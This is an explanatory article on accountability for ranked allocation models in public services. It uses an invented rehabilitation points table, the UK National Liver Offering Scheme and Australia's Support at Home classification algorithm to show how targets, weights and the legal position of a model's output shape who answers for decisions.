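# Accountability for algorithmic rankings in healthcare and water allocation

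## What ranked allocation models do and what accountability requires

A ranked allocation model is a rule, statistical score or machine-learning model that orders people, places or projects for a scarce resource, or sorts them into funding or priority levels. Public agencies use these models to decide who gets a donor liver, how much home care an older Australian receives, whose lead water pipe a utility digs up first and which farms must stop pumping from a river. A model's output is what it returns in a single case, such as a score, rank, funding level or priority category.

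An official usually remains the legal decision-maker in these programmes, but agencies often let the model's output take effect unless someone changes it, and people seldom do. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to a body that can question it and impose consequences. That duty is hard to assign here because the official who signed the decision may know little about the ranking, which may have been designed by people who signed nothing.

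### Why agencies adopt rankings

Agencies have good reasons to rank. If a health service has 40 places and 130 applicants, somebody will have to put them in order, and the alternatives to a written formula are rarely neutral. First come, first served favours people whose doctors act quickly, and case-by-case judgement can favour people whose doctors are persistent.

A formula also gives the same facts the same score in different towns, where officials might have weighed them differently. It saves time, since one person reading 130 applications at 45 minutes each needs more than two working weeks, while a computer sorts them at once. It also gives some protection against favouritism, because an official who wants to help a friend must make a departure (a decision that differs from the model's output or an allocation out of ranked order), which a colleague or auditor can see in the record.

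Bodies that investigate complaints against government accept much of this. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, lists efficiency and more consistent decisions among the benefits of automated systems. The NSW Ombudsman, who oversees agencies in the state of New South Wales, also listed accuracy and less individual bias in a 2021 report to the state parliament. Both ombudsmen say these benefits depend on the agency designing the system properly.

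The condition matters because applying the same rules to everyone also repeats any mistake in those rules. A wrong entry in a points table shifts the score of everyone it applies to, so it can harm many more applicants than an official who misreads one file. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for officials who prepare Australian federal bills, lists a large volume of inaccurate decisions in a short period among the risks of automation.

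### An invented case

A hypothetical regional health authority runs a residential rehabilitation programme for people recovering from a stroke. It has 40 places each quarter and 130 applicants, including Joan Pettit, aged 71. Under the statute, the authority's medical director "may offer a place to a person who needs it". She has passed that power to the programme manager, who is now her delegate. A delegate is an official who exercises a decision-making power that the law gives to someone more senior.

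1. Before anyone applies, a panel of five clinicians chooses what the ranking should favour. It could put first the people in greatest difficulty or the people whom the programme would help most. The panel settles on a mixture: up to 40 points for trouble walking, up to 30 for trouble washing and dressing, 15 for living alone, and up to 15 for expected benefit.
2. A contractor builds the software. To save the nurses time, he chooses to fill in the "lives alone" field from the patient's last hospital record.
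3. A ward nurse enters Joan's details. She has to judge how badly Joan walks (24 points out of 40), how well she manages washing and dressing (18 out of 30) and how much she stands to gain (9 out of 15). The household field already reads "lives with spouse". That was true until Joan's husband died in March. The nurse leaves it alone.
4. The software adds up the points: 24 + 18 + 0 + 9 = 51.
5. The software sorts the 130 scores, and Joan comes 52nd. The authority's computing staff have chosen how to break ties, and have also chosen to show the manager only the first 40 names.
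6. The manager opens the list and finds a button that approves all 40. He could open the files, ask for the next 20 names or change the order. He presses the button, and his signature goes on the decision.
7. Joan receives a letter. Whoever wrote the template chose to mention "high demand" and to leave out the score, the household field and the way to appeal.

The addition in step 4 is the only part of the process that involves no choices. With the household field corrected, Joan would have scored 66. The fortieth person on the list scored 58, so Joan would have taken that person's place. Errors in a ranking are awkward to repair because, while the number of places stays fixed, moving one person up moves another down.

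The Commonwealth Ombudsman recognises the problem in step 3. It warns that fields filled from earlier records can carry outdated information into a decision without any officer examining it, and advises agencies to have the system prompt for fresh information first.

In the opinion essay *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, the management professor Michael Santoro (2026) argues that a human reviewer who appears only at the end of the chain, much as the manager does, approves outputs that earlier choices of objectives, data and weights have already shaped. His argument concerns adaptive systems that set their own intermediate goals, and he accepts that human review preserved accountability when older tools only ranked options for an official. Joan's case suggests that he concedes too much, because her authority uses nothing more advanced than addition and the manager still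 never sees the choice that lost her the place.

Another of Santoro's distinctions, between administrative and political errors, fits the case better. Administrative errors include poor data or calibration, while political errors occur when officials fail to define and authorise a trade-off between values. The out-of-date household field is an administrative error. But five clinicians in this authority also decided that living alone should earn 15 points when trouble walking can earn 40. That was a political decision about who should come first, and no one accountable to voters took part in it.

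### Three technical kinds

The panel's points table is a fixed rule. People wrote every condition and weight, and anyone with the table can recompute Joan's score by hand.

The authority could have used a statistical score instead. Its analysts would take the records of, say, 4,000 former patients and estimate how strongly each fact about a patient predicted a return to independent living within six months. They would then turn the estimates into fixed weights. The formula might look much like the panel's, but the 15 points for living alone would come from past data and the analysts' choice of what to predict.

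A machine learning algorithm learns the pattern from the records and may combine hundreds of fields. Living alone may have no single weight, because its effect on the score can depend on every other field. Some systems also retrain on new records, so the same facts can produce a different score a few months later. The distinction between statistical models and machine learning is loose, since textbooks on both cover simple regression.

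*Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, by Australia's information regulator, the OAIC, recommends that agencies name every type of automated decision-making they use, from simple calculators to machine learning. An agency that discloses only its "AI" leaves out the simpler tools.

### Three legal positions

A technical description explains how the model produces an output, and the legal position describes how that output affects the person on the list.

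An output is advice when the official must make the decision and may give the output whatever weight it deserves. It is a default when it takes effect unless the official uses an override power, meaning legal authority to replace the output with a decision of one's own. It is a binding rule when the law attaches the result to the output and the official has no power to choose another. In Joan's case the same score of 51 would have these consequences:

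| Legal position | What the manager may do | What Joan can ask him to justify | Where a complaint about the 15 points belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Decide each case himself, with the score as one piece of information | His own judgement of her case | With the manager, if he relied on them, and with the authority |
| Default | Let the list stand or override it | His failure to step in | With the authority that adopted the list |
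| Binding rule | Check the facts and apply the ranking | The accuracy of her record | With the minister or legislature that made the rule |

Australian drafting practice is similar. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel distinguishes systems that make an administrative decision from those that recommend one or support the person deciding, and requires express legislative authority when the system makes the decision. The legislation must then nominate someone, by position or title, as ultimately responsible, and the system's decision is treated as that person's. This provides a named decision-maker, an official who can be asked to justify the decision, but it cannot ensure that the official has reviewed anything.

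By law, the ranking at Joan's authority can only be advice, because the statute says "may". The Commonwealth Ombudsman counts that word as one of the signs of discretion, a power to choose among outcomes in light of a person's circumstances. In practice, the single-button screen makes the ranking the default, and in a busy quarter the manager treats it as a binding rule.

Revenue NSW, which collects unpaid fines in New South Wales, automated the seizure of money from debtors' bank accounts, although the statute left that step to discretion. According to iTnews' *Revenue NSW unlawfully collected debts using automated system*, the agency acted unlawfully between 2016 and 2019 and in some cases emptied the accounts of vulnerable people. The legal lesson also applies to ranking, where an agency can abandon its discretion to a simple formula as easily as to a neural network.

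This is the main reason a ranking's legal position matters more for accountability than the kind of model that produces it. If the authority keeps the points table but changes the ranking's legal position, Joan has to ask a different person a different question. If it keeps the ranking as advice but replaces the table with machine learning, the manager still owes her the same explanation, though he will find it much harder to give.

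A manager who cannot tell why a model ranked Joan 52nd cannot sensibly decide how much weight to give her rank, and he may have to either ignore the output or obey it. The kind of model an agency uses therefore limits which legal positions it can honestly claim. But using only a points table does not settle who must answer for the result.

### Bovens's test of accountability

People often use "accountability" as a general word for good government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which is about the institutions of the European Union, Mark Bovens gave a narrower definition that an investigator could check. It has seven parts: (1) there is a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which (2) the actor is obliged (3) to explain and justify (4) his or her own conduct, (5) the forum can ask questions, (6) it can pass judgement, and (7) the actor may face consequences.

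The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a superior. Consequences range from fines and discipline to a ruined reputation, and they include the forum's power to block or amend the decision. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because he thinks that possibility separates being held to account from merely supplying information. The forum does not have to impose them. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone can report to a parliament that can. A later account, *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, keeps the same sequence of explanation, debate with judgement, and consequences.

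The definition excludes several practices that agencies call accountability. If the health authority put its points table on a website, it would be more transparent, but no particular body would have to examine the table or the manager's use of it. If the panel consulted stroke patients before setting the weights, that would be participation, which might produce a better table but would not make anyone explain afterwards what they had done.

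Suppose Joan finds out how to appeal and goes to a tribunal that offers merits review, which means it can make a new decision as well as check whether the old one was lawful. The manager is the actor and the tribunal is the forum. The tribunal can question him, find fault with the decision and replace it, so the arrangement formally meets the test.

It fails when the manager has to justify his conduct. He can report that Joan came 52nd, but that describes the output, and all he did was open a list and press a button. His only reason for doing so is the list. Because the statute made the ranking advisory, this answer amounts to an admission that he did not decide. The tribunal may still correct the outcome in Joan's case, but it will learn almost nothing about an official's reasons for choosing the first 40 names, because no official formed a view on whether they were the right ones.

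Better software would help a little. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends that a system expressly notify officials when the final decision is a matter for their judgement, and that it be able to record their reasoning. The tribunal could then at least see whether the manager had looked beyond the rank. But a reminder does not ensure that he looks, and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it) makes him less likely to.

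The tribunal would also face what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that an outsider can hardly tell who should answer for it. The panel, the contractor, the nurse, the computing staff and the manager all had a part in Joan's letter. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to proceed. It can hold the whole organisation to account, which avoids the need to identify individuals. It can start with the person at the top, here the medical director, and leave her to question those below. It can hold any member responsible for what the group did, which Bovens thinks is fair only in special settings such as small bodies that decide together. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which takes the most work but which Bovens considers the most morally adequate approach.

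The last course is at least feasible for the stale household field, because both the contractor's design and the nurse's omission can be traced. It is harder to find anyone to answer for the 15 points. The panel is the kind of small body that could answer for them collectively, but Joan is appealing the decision to refuse her a place, and the panel never made a decision about her.

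## Choosing what the ranking rewards

Each quarter, the manager who approves the list at Joan's authority relies on the panel's decision that living alone is worth 15 points, and his successors will too until somebody reconsiders the points table. Agencies make most decisions like this when they set a model's target (the quantity they want the ranking to increase), its time horizon (how far into the future the model counts that quantity) and its weights (how much each fact about a person affects the result).

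The British scheme for offering donor livers is a useful case because the committees behind it have published much of their working. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ allocation in the UK, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme on 20 March 2018. The scheme ranks most adult patients by a statistical measure, the Transplant Benefit Score, which a computer recalculates for every eligible patient each time a suitable liver becomes available. *Patient and transplant staff experiences with TBS*, the Health Research Authority's summary of an interview study, states that the score is not artificial intelligence and that it leaves doctors less autonomy than the system it replaced.

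### Who chose the target

Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by geographical zone, and within each centre to patients according to their estimated need. In November 2013 NHS Blood and Transplant set up a working unit to compare other methods for non-emergency adult patients. It asked the unit to recommend the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient registers, according to its current policy, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). A year later the unit recommended ranking patients by transplant benefit, the difference between a patient's expected survival with a particular liver and without any transplant.

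*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, the scheme's own evaluation by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes how statisticians tested the idea by simulating three rankings on patient records they had kept out of the model-building. The first ranked patients by need, starting with those expected to survive the shortest time without a transplant. The second ranked them by utility, starting with those expected to survive the longest after one. The third used the difference between the two survival times. The statisticians counted deaths on the waiting list and years of life, and the third ranking performed best.

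The simulation shows which formula best serves those aims. The unit was given the aims in its brief, and both are measured by length of life. If NHS Blood and Transplant had asked for the most equal waiting times, or the most relief from disabling symptoms, another formula might have performed best. Surgeons who take calls about named patients today are working with a formula chosen to meet aims that others set in 2013.

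### From the donor to the first offer

For a liver from an adult donor who has died by brain-stem criteria, the process runs as follows.

1. Patients in the most urgent categories come first, followed by other priority groups such as those who need a heart or lung with the liver. If the donor's liver is suitable for splitting, children and small adults also have a chance at part of it before the other adults.
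2. The computer then draws at random between two lists. With 90% probability it selects patients who have chronic liver disease or liver cancer, whom it ranks by the score. With 10% probability it selects patients with "variant syndromes", such as intractable itch, whom it ranks by waiting time.
3. On the first list, it keeps patients of a suitable blood group whose weight is within 20 kg of the donor's. It collects 16 facts about each patient, including age, disease, blood tests and any tumours, and six about the donor, including age, diabetes and cause of death.
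4. One model estimates the patient's survival over the next five years without a transplant.
5. Another estimates the patient's survival over five years with this particular liver.
6. The computer subtracts the first estimate from the second. The patient with the largest difference gets the first offer.

The centre has 45 minutes to reply and may accept the liver only for the patient named in the offer. If the donor died after their circulation stopped, the centre chooses the recipient instead.

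Both models use Cox regression, a standard method for estimating how each fact about a patient multiplies the risk of an event at any moment. People had to choose which past patients, years and events to include. The model of survival after transplant, for instance, treats failure of the new liver the same as death.

### Two patients and a five-year limit

Suppose Alan, aged 64, and Ruth, aged 31, are both suitable for the same liver. The invented figures below give the average chance that each patient would be alive during each of the next five years.

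| Year | Alan, with transplant | Alan, without | Ruth, with transplant | Ruth, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 55% | 92% | 80% |
| 2 | 90% | 15% | 89% | 60% |
| 3 | 87% | 5% | 87% | 45% |
| 4 | 85% | 2% | 85% | 32% |
| 5 | 83% | 1% | 83% | 23% |
| Expected years of life | 4.38 | 0.78 | 4.36 | 2.40 |

A 93% chance of being alive during a year counts as 0.93 of a year, so the bottom row is the sum of each column. Alan's score is 4.38 − 0.78 = 3.60 years, or 1,314 days. Ruth's is 4.36 − 2.40 = 1.96 years, or 715 days, so Alan gets the offer.

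The gap between the two patients comes almost entirely from the columns for survival without a transplant. With a new liver, both will probably survive to the end of year five, and the score doesn't count survival beyond that. So for these two patients, a score designed to balance need against utility works very much like a ranking by need.

Now suppose that after year five Alan could expect another 6 years with the transplant and none without it, while Ruth could expect another 20 with it and 1 without. Over their whole lives, Alan would gain 9.6 years and Ruth about 21. Removing the five-year limit puts Ruth ahead of Alan, because the limit leaves out 19 of the 21 years she would gain.

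The limit began as a practical matter. Seven patient organisations, in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response to a review of the scheme, attribute it to the lack of longer-term data when the scheme was set up. They argue that it understates the benefit to younger people and that, with more data now available, the scheme should give more weight to later years. (PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that often begins in early adulthood.)

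A longer horizon would not automatically be fairer. The score compares this liver with no liver, but Ruth's real alternative is probably a different liver some months from now. She has a good chance of living long enough to receive it, and Alan does not, so giving him this one might save both. A lifetime horizon would also push most older patients behind most younger ones, which many people would find hard to accept from a public health service.

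The comparison with "no liver at all" also causes a statistical problem. Most patients have had a transplant, died or come off the list within two years, so the last three years of the forecast have little data behind them. NHS Blood and Transplant's methods paper of November 2021, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, describes how a second working unit of six hospital doctors and two statisticians dealt with this. The unit looked at other registries, estimated survival curves that its members considered clinically relevant, and agreed to use those simulated curves in the score. The curves rest on the members' judgement, which was probably better than an extrapolation from a handful of patients, but it affects everyone's place in the queue.

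### Results for the whole waiting list

Allen and her co-authors compared registry data from before and after the launch. In the first two years, the score allocated 68% of livers from brain-dead donors to non-emergency adults and larger children. Deaths on the waiting list fell (p<0.0001), survival measured from registration improved (p=0.005), and survival after transplant did not get worse. The scheme was designed to produce these results. But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the score's effects from those of other changes in the same years, and some of the researchers had helped to build or oversee the scheme.

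Later monitoring shows that waiting-list outcomes under the scheme have ranged from much better than under the old system to slightly worse, depending on the year, though the pandemic disrupted part of the period. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which runs to September 2025, tracks the share of non-emergency adults who died on the list or came off it because they had deteriorated. Within a year of registration, the share was 10% to 11% before the scheme and has been 6% to 12% since. Within two years, it was 12% to 14% before and has been 9% to 14% since. Patient survival one year after transplant did not differ significantly over time (p=0.53 for livers from brain-dead donors).

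### Liver cancer and the weights

Totals for a whole waiting list can improve while one group on it does badly. In a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues reported that the score had rarely allocated livers to patients with cancer during its first three years. Those patients were 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to die on the list or leave it because their condition had deteriorated (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06).

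The letter describes a simulation run to find out why. Adding a cancer to simulated patients with chronic liver disease, with everything else unchanged, lowered their chance of an offer because the formula predicted that cancer would help them survive without a transplant. A small tumour multiplied predicted survival by 2.08, with the middle half of results between 1.38 and 5.05, and a large tumour multiplied it by 1.49.

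The 2021 methods paper suggests how a formula could come to predict this. The formula uses separate models of waiting-list survival for patients with and without cancer. The original cancer model was based on 660 registrations and the other on 3,859. Most of the cancer patients had fairly well-functioning livers. Their median bilirubin, a blood measure that rises as the liver fails, was 21, compared with 57 in the other group. Adding a tumour to the record of someone whose liver is failing therefore moves that person into a model based mainly on people with healthier livers.

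A choice about dates may have widened the gap. The original models included the year of a patient's registration, so the designers had to assign a past year to every new patient. They used 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for patients with it. According to tables published by NHS Blood and Transplant, this meant estimating the need of patients without cancer as if they had registered in the year with the highest estimated risk, and the need of patients with cancer as if they had registered in one of the safer years, when the estimated risk was less than half that in 2011. Probably no one meant the choice of years as a decision about who should get a liver.

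NHS Blood and Transplant had noticed the shortage of offers before the letter appeared. Its monitoring committee raised the matter, and in November 2019 its Liver Advisory Group agreed to set up the second working unit. The unit expanded the set of waiting-list records from 4,827 to 8,393 registrations, moved new patients to the most recent group of years, and agreed to keep only statistically significant factors. It ran 14 simulations and compared them with what happened to real patients in 2018–19. The new estimates took effect on 4 October 2022, nearly three years after the advisory group agreed to act and five months before the letter was published. The letter lists 28 inputs, while the current policy has 22, so the letter's simulations appear to describe the older version.

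The organisation has answered its critics more broadly by saying that it watches for such problems. Allen and colleagues maintain that the scheme met its objectives and that staff investigate signs that some patients may be losing out. In April 2025 the seven patient organisations were still asking whether the change for cancer patients had worked.

The update also produced an odd result. In the working unit's new tables for patients without cancer, being in hospital was associated with roughly half the risk of dying on the list (hazard ratio 0.55, confidence interval 0.31 to 0.97). Applied as it stood, this factor would have lowered the estimated need of people ill enough to be in hospital. On 23 May 2023, after discussion in two committees, NHS Blood and Transplant set the factor to zero, probably because of this result. The unit had chosen to include factors that were statistically significant,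 and within eight months of the launch clinicians had to overrule one that met that test.

### Age and suffering

The five people who wrote the letter later worked with four others on a 2024 modelling study of age, which PSC Support and the other charities quote. They calculated scores by combining synthetic data with the records of people assessed at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023, of whom 1,808 had complete data and were ill enough to join the waiting list. The median score was 1,317 days for patients aged 60 or over and 706 for those aged 25 to 49. The formula predicted similar survival after a transplant, 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger. Without a transplant, predicted survival was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger, so Alan and Ruth are close to typical.

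The two age groups had the same median severity on UKELD, the British measure that guided allocation before 2018. But some older patients could score high enough to be likely to receive an offer with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, whereas many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The American and Eurotransplant systems, which the researchers used for comparison, did not prioritise by age.

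How damaging this is depends on whether older people really die so much sooner without a transplant. UKELD is calculated from blood tests and ignores age, so equal UKELD scores do not prove equal risk. Some of the difference may be real. Death rates on the list also became more equal across age groups after the scheme began, which is a reasonable point in its favour. But the researchers warned that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list records might make the predictions inaccurate. They also worked with modelled scores from one centre's patients and did not count actual offers.

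Neither side of that argument addresses how patients feel while they wait. The score gives a day on the sofa, too ill to work, the same value as an ordinary day. One patient who contributed to the charities' response described an itch so constant that sleep was almost impossible. That patient waited two years on the variant-syndrome list, where the score does not apply. The charities want quality of life included in the offering decision, but accept that it is hard to measure across diseases.

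### Who can change it

The Liver Advisory Group writes the allocation policy on behalf of NHS Blood and Transplant. Its Core Group reviews the policy, and a monitoring committee follows the results. Since 2020, the Organ and Tissue Donation and Transplantation Clinical Audit Risk and Effectiveness Group (OTDT CARE) has given final approval. It approved the current version in August 2025, which took effect on 3 October. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, says that recommendations from the wider review go to NHS Blood and Transplant's medical director and senior management team.

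Ruth could therefore complain about the five-year limit to any of five groups and still struggle to find the person who decided on it. This is Bovens's problem of many hands, and it arises here even though the organisation documents its work unusually well. The NHS Blood and Transplant policy records annual discussions of its principles with patient groups, so patients have had a say, but the second working unit's published membership did not include a patient.

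The target may now change. In *NLOS*, a statement of 29 September 2025 on the review's draft report, the charity PSC Support welcomes proposals for a simpler score based on need, which would include quality of life and no longer use age as an unadjusted variable. It also cites the draft as evidence that some agreed changes to the existing scheme had waited more than five years. PSC Support represents patients who would probably gain from the new approach, but the delay is a problem for everyone on the list. In December, Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe sat on the second working unit and co-wrote the critical letter.

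### When the target is a stand-in

The liver score predicts something close to what its designers cared about, but many agencies cannot measure their real aim and pick a substitute. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. The aim was to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the score predicted how much their care would cost.

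Cost is an imperfect substitute for illness because spending also depends on whether people can get treatment. It is appealing because every insurer records it and sick people tend to cost more. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so at any given score the Black patients were sicker. Researchers found this by testing for group differences in a score already in use. The model could have done well on a check that only compared predicted with actual costs.

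The liver data had a related problem. Before 2018 doctors generally gave livers to the patients in greatest need, who therefore left the waiting-list records just when their risk of death was highest. A model that ignored this would have underestimated the risk of waiting. The statisticians corrected for it by giving more weight to similar patients who had stayed on the list, but this left wide margins of error. Anyone who trains a ranking on the results of an earlier allocation system should expect the same difficulty.

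### What to write down and sign before launch

Before adopting a ranking, an agency should record its main choices in language an applicant could follow. The liver scheme shows what the record needs to contain.

| Choice | What the liver scheme does | What the agency should record |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Ranks by the difference in survival with and without a transplant | The aims it rejected, and who would have come first under them |
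| Horizon | Stops counting after five years | How the order changes with a shorter and a longer limit |
| Comparison | Assumes the patient never gets a liver | Whether unsuccessful applicants will really get nothing, or only wait longer |
| Omissions | Leaves out symptoms and quality of life | Which groups lose by this, and when the agency will look at it again |
| Separate queues | Reserves about 10% of draws for variant syndromes | How it fixed the share, and who can alter it |
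| Gaps in the data | Uses simulated survival curves | Who agreed to the assumptions, and what evidence they had |
| Later changes | Sends them through several committees | Who can change a weight, and what tests must come first |

The last row matters even for small technical releases. When NHS Blood and Transplant updated its kidney and pancreas schemes on 11 September 2019, an untested change also slipped into the liver scheme. For eight days, it affected how many patients appeared as named candidates for a liver.

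A senior official with the power to reject the model should sign the record, because an applicant who has only a committee's minutes has no particular person to question. At Joan's authority, that official would be the medical director. The director's entry for the disputed weight might read: "We give 15 points for living alone because these patients have no one to help them practise at home. Without the points, six of last quarter's 40 places would have gone to other people." If Joan disagreed, she would know to ask the director about it.

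## Deciding whether the output advises or binds, and who decides

The medical director who signs for the 15 points at Joan's authority can also tell her manager to set the points table aside when it does not fit a patient, because the statute uses the word "may". In Australia's federal home care system, by contrast, a computer program has set both the funding level and the priority of older applicants since 1 November 2025, and the staff who assess them are not allowed to change either result. Within a year, a senior official had told senators that the assessor's decision was "to run the algorithm", the Senate had passed a bill to restore human judgement, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman had called the health department's administration of the system unreasonable.

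### From interview to funding level

The Support at Home programme pays for services such as showering, cleaning and meal preparation. Assessors record each applicant's needs in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire connected to two algorithms.

1. An assessor interviews the older person, for up to three hours if the needs are complex. About 24% of assessments take place by telephone.
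2. The assessor answers set questions, uses one or more of 11 clinical tests (of mobility or memory, for example) and can add notes in free text.
3. The classification algorithm turns the set answers into a funding level, or finds that the person does not qualify for ongoing help. It makes no use of the free-text notes.
4. A separate algorithm puts the person in a priority category. Target waits range from one month to seven or eight, depending on the category.
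5. The assessor and the older person write a support plan that fits the funding.
6. An assessment delegate, who holds the legal power to approve the result, checks the record and approves the services and the funding level.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom-of-information law, describes the three layers of the classification algorithm. The algorithm starts with what the person can do, then considers how well their existing help meets their needs, and finally adds "compounding factors" that make their situation more complicated than that of someone with similar abilities. The Aged Care Rules 2025 spell out the first two layers but leave out the regression equations for the third, which are statistical formulas that estimate how much each compounding factor adds.

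The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* page describes the algorithm as rules-based. More exactly, it is a fixed rule with a statistical score on top.

Nora, an invented applicant, is 84 and has dementia. She can stand, wash and dress without help, but she leaves the hot tap running and puts on summer clothes in winter. An assessor who records that she can shower herself would be correct. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to the Senate from the official who monitors the aged care system, argues that the algorithm that assigns funding levels gives physical independence too much weight at the start. People like Nora may therefore be directed toward a low funding level before the algorithm takes their dementia into account. The Inspector-General also objects that the algorithm assigns a level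 without first working out which services the person needs and what they would cost.

### What the 2023 trial could show

Work on the tool began in 2020. In 2022, Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors interviewed actors playing older people and could override the result. The department then ran a three-month national trial from April 2023, mainly to gather data for refining the classification system. That trial collected 22,002 assessments.

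The department asked Taylor Fry, a consultancy, whether the data were good enough for that purpose. Taylor Fry examined the data but not the models the department was building from them. Its opinion mainly concerned a classification system that would run alongside ordinary funding assessments in 2024–25, and it thought any such system should prudently run for a period before affecting anyone's funding. The consultants wrote that their review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. They urged the department not to rely on their opinion alone.

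They also found gaps in the testing. Fewer than 3% of participants took the two incontinence tests or the depression test, probably because few met the criteria for them. Assessors hardly used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them that the tests were important. This is troubling given the Inspector-General's later complaint about dementia, although nobody has shown that the missing tests caused the problem.

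A trial of this kind can supply data for a formula and show that assessors are able to complete the questionnaire, but it cannot show how often the finished formula gives the right funding level. To measure that, the department could have asked experienced clinicians to set levels for a sample of people without seeing the algorithm's results, then compared their levels with the algorithm's. Nobody trialled the algorithm before its rollout, according to evidence at a Senate estimates hearing reported by Aged Care Guide.

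Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* points out that each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate, and that the errors compound when an assessor uses several together. If someone took all 11, and each independently gave the right answer 95% of the time, the chance of 11 right answers would be about 57%. Few people take them all, and many errors would not change the funding level, but studies that validated the tests individually do not establish how accurate they are in combination.

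### The instruction of October 2025

Officials later testified that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. The assessment workforce received its detailed instructions much later. On 14 October 2025, less than three weeks before the launch, a senior official was still circulating dot points on the subject. Five days later, another official warned colleagues that some draft instructions "still run into the authority issue". The department blacked out most of that exchange before releasing it, so it is unclear what the issue was.

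The department planned to send the new assessment manual to assessors on 31 October, the day before the system began. The accompanying message said assessors could override the tool's result only to recommend a short-term service, such as end-of-life or restorative care, or a place in residential care. They were not to override it to move someone between ongoing home-care levels. Talking points for managers said that assessors "must" accept an ongoing level from the tool because section 81-10 of the Rules allowed no other.

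The override button stayed in the software, and anyone who used it had to give a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise inappropriate ones with the assessment organisations, at first in a "supportive and educational" way. According to a set of prepared questions and answers, assessors could not override the result for First Nations people but should consider using culturally appropriate tests.

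The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that in 2026 senators asked the department what assessors were now for. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary, confirmed that the law did not permit the delegate to override the classification. Senator David Pocock replied that delegates were apparently the decision-makers for something they could not change. Atkinson said delegates checked that assessors had filled in the tool as trained. She said the assessor's decision was "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the record accurately represented the person, and did not include the algorithm's outcome.

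When asked who had removed the override, her colleague Greg Pugh said the decision was "made by government". The officials could not say how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's result.

### The case for removing discretion

To explain why the department wanted less discretion, Pugh told the senators that under the old programme, Home Care Packages, people with similar clinical needs received very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 about 20–25% of packages were approved at level four, the highest, but the share was as high as 60% in some jurisdictions. He also said that some people had received more than they needed, and cited $4 billion of unspent package money.

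Money is also limited. The Inspector-General of Aged Care reported that 100,191 people were waiting for an ongoing Support at Home place at 31 March 2026. A binding formula protects people further down the queue, because an assessor who meets a distressed family has a strong reason to raise the level of support and little reason to think about others who are waiting.

The regional figures show that something was wrong, but not how much of it was due to assessors. As reported, they are not adjusted for differences in age, illness or family support between jurisdictions. Only very large differences would explain a gap between 25% and 60%, but the department could have checked by having assessors from several regions score the same case files.

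The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people may leave funds unspent if they received too much, are saving for a crisis or have no local provider with staff. When MPs questioned a more recent underspend of $1.4 billion across aged care, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed providers' limited capacity, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

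Removing the override also leaves much of the old discretion in place. The algorithm gives the same level to everyone with the same answers, but two assessors may answer differently about the same person. One may record that Nora showers independently, while another who has seen the hot tap may record that she needs supervision. Pugh acknowledged that the tool "is only as strong as the information entered into it". The department would need to measure separately how consistently assessors answer.

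### What the Ombudsman found and did not test

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation of automated aged care assessments in April 2026. In *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Australian Human Rights Commission supported the investigation and called human oversight essential. The Ombudsman's report followed on 26 October.

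The fullest press account, EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), reports that the Ombudsman found the department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate. Public information did not adequately explain how the tool turned answers into results, and he considered it a "technological black box" without more openness. He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission into Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that wrongly calculated welfare debts.

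A year earlier, an official had written in the internal papers that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that outside experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be accurate, because regression equations are easy to inspect for anyone who has them, but the department had not published them. On 6 October 2026 it released information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use the information to reproduce a result.

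The department defended its preparation by citing the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which summarises the Guardian's coverage, adds that he found no meaningful consultation on the current model. The department also had not enforced quality-control terms in its contracts with assessment organisations or checked that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications.

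That last finding weakens the department's case more than it may seem to. If the formula is binding and only the answers can vary, the government is relying on the people who enter those answers to make the whole system fair.

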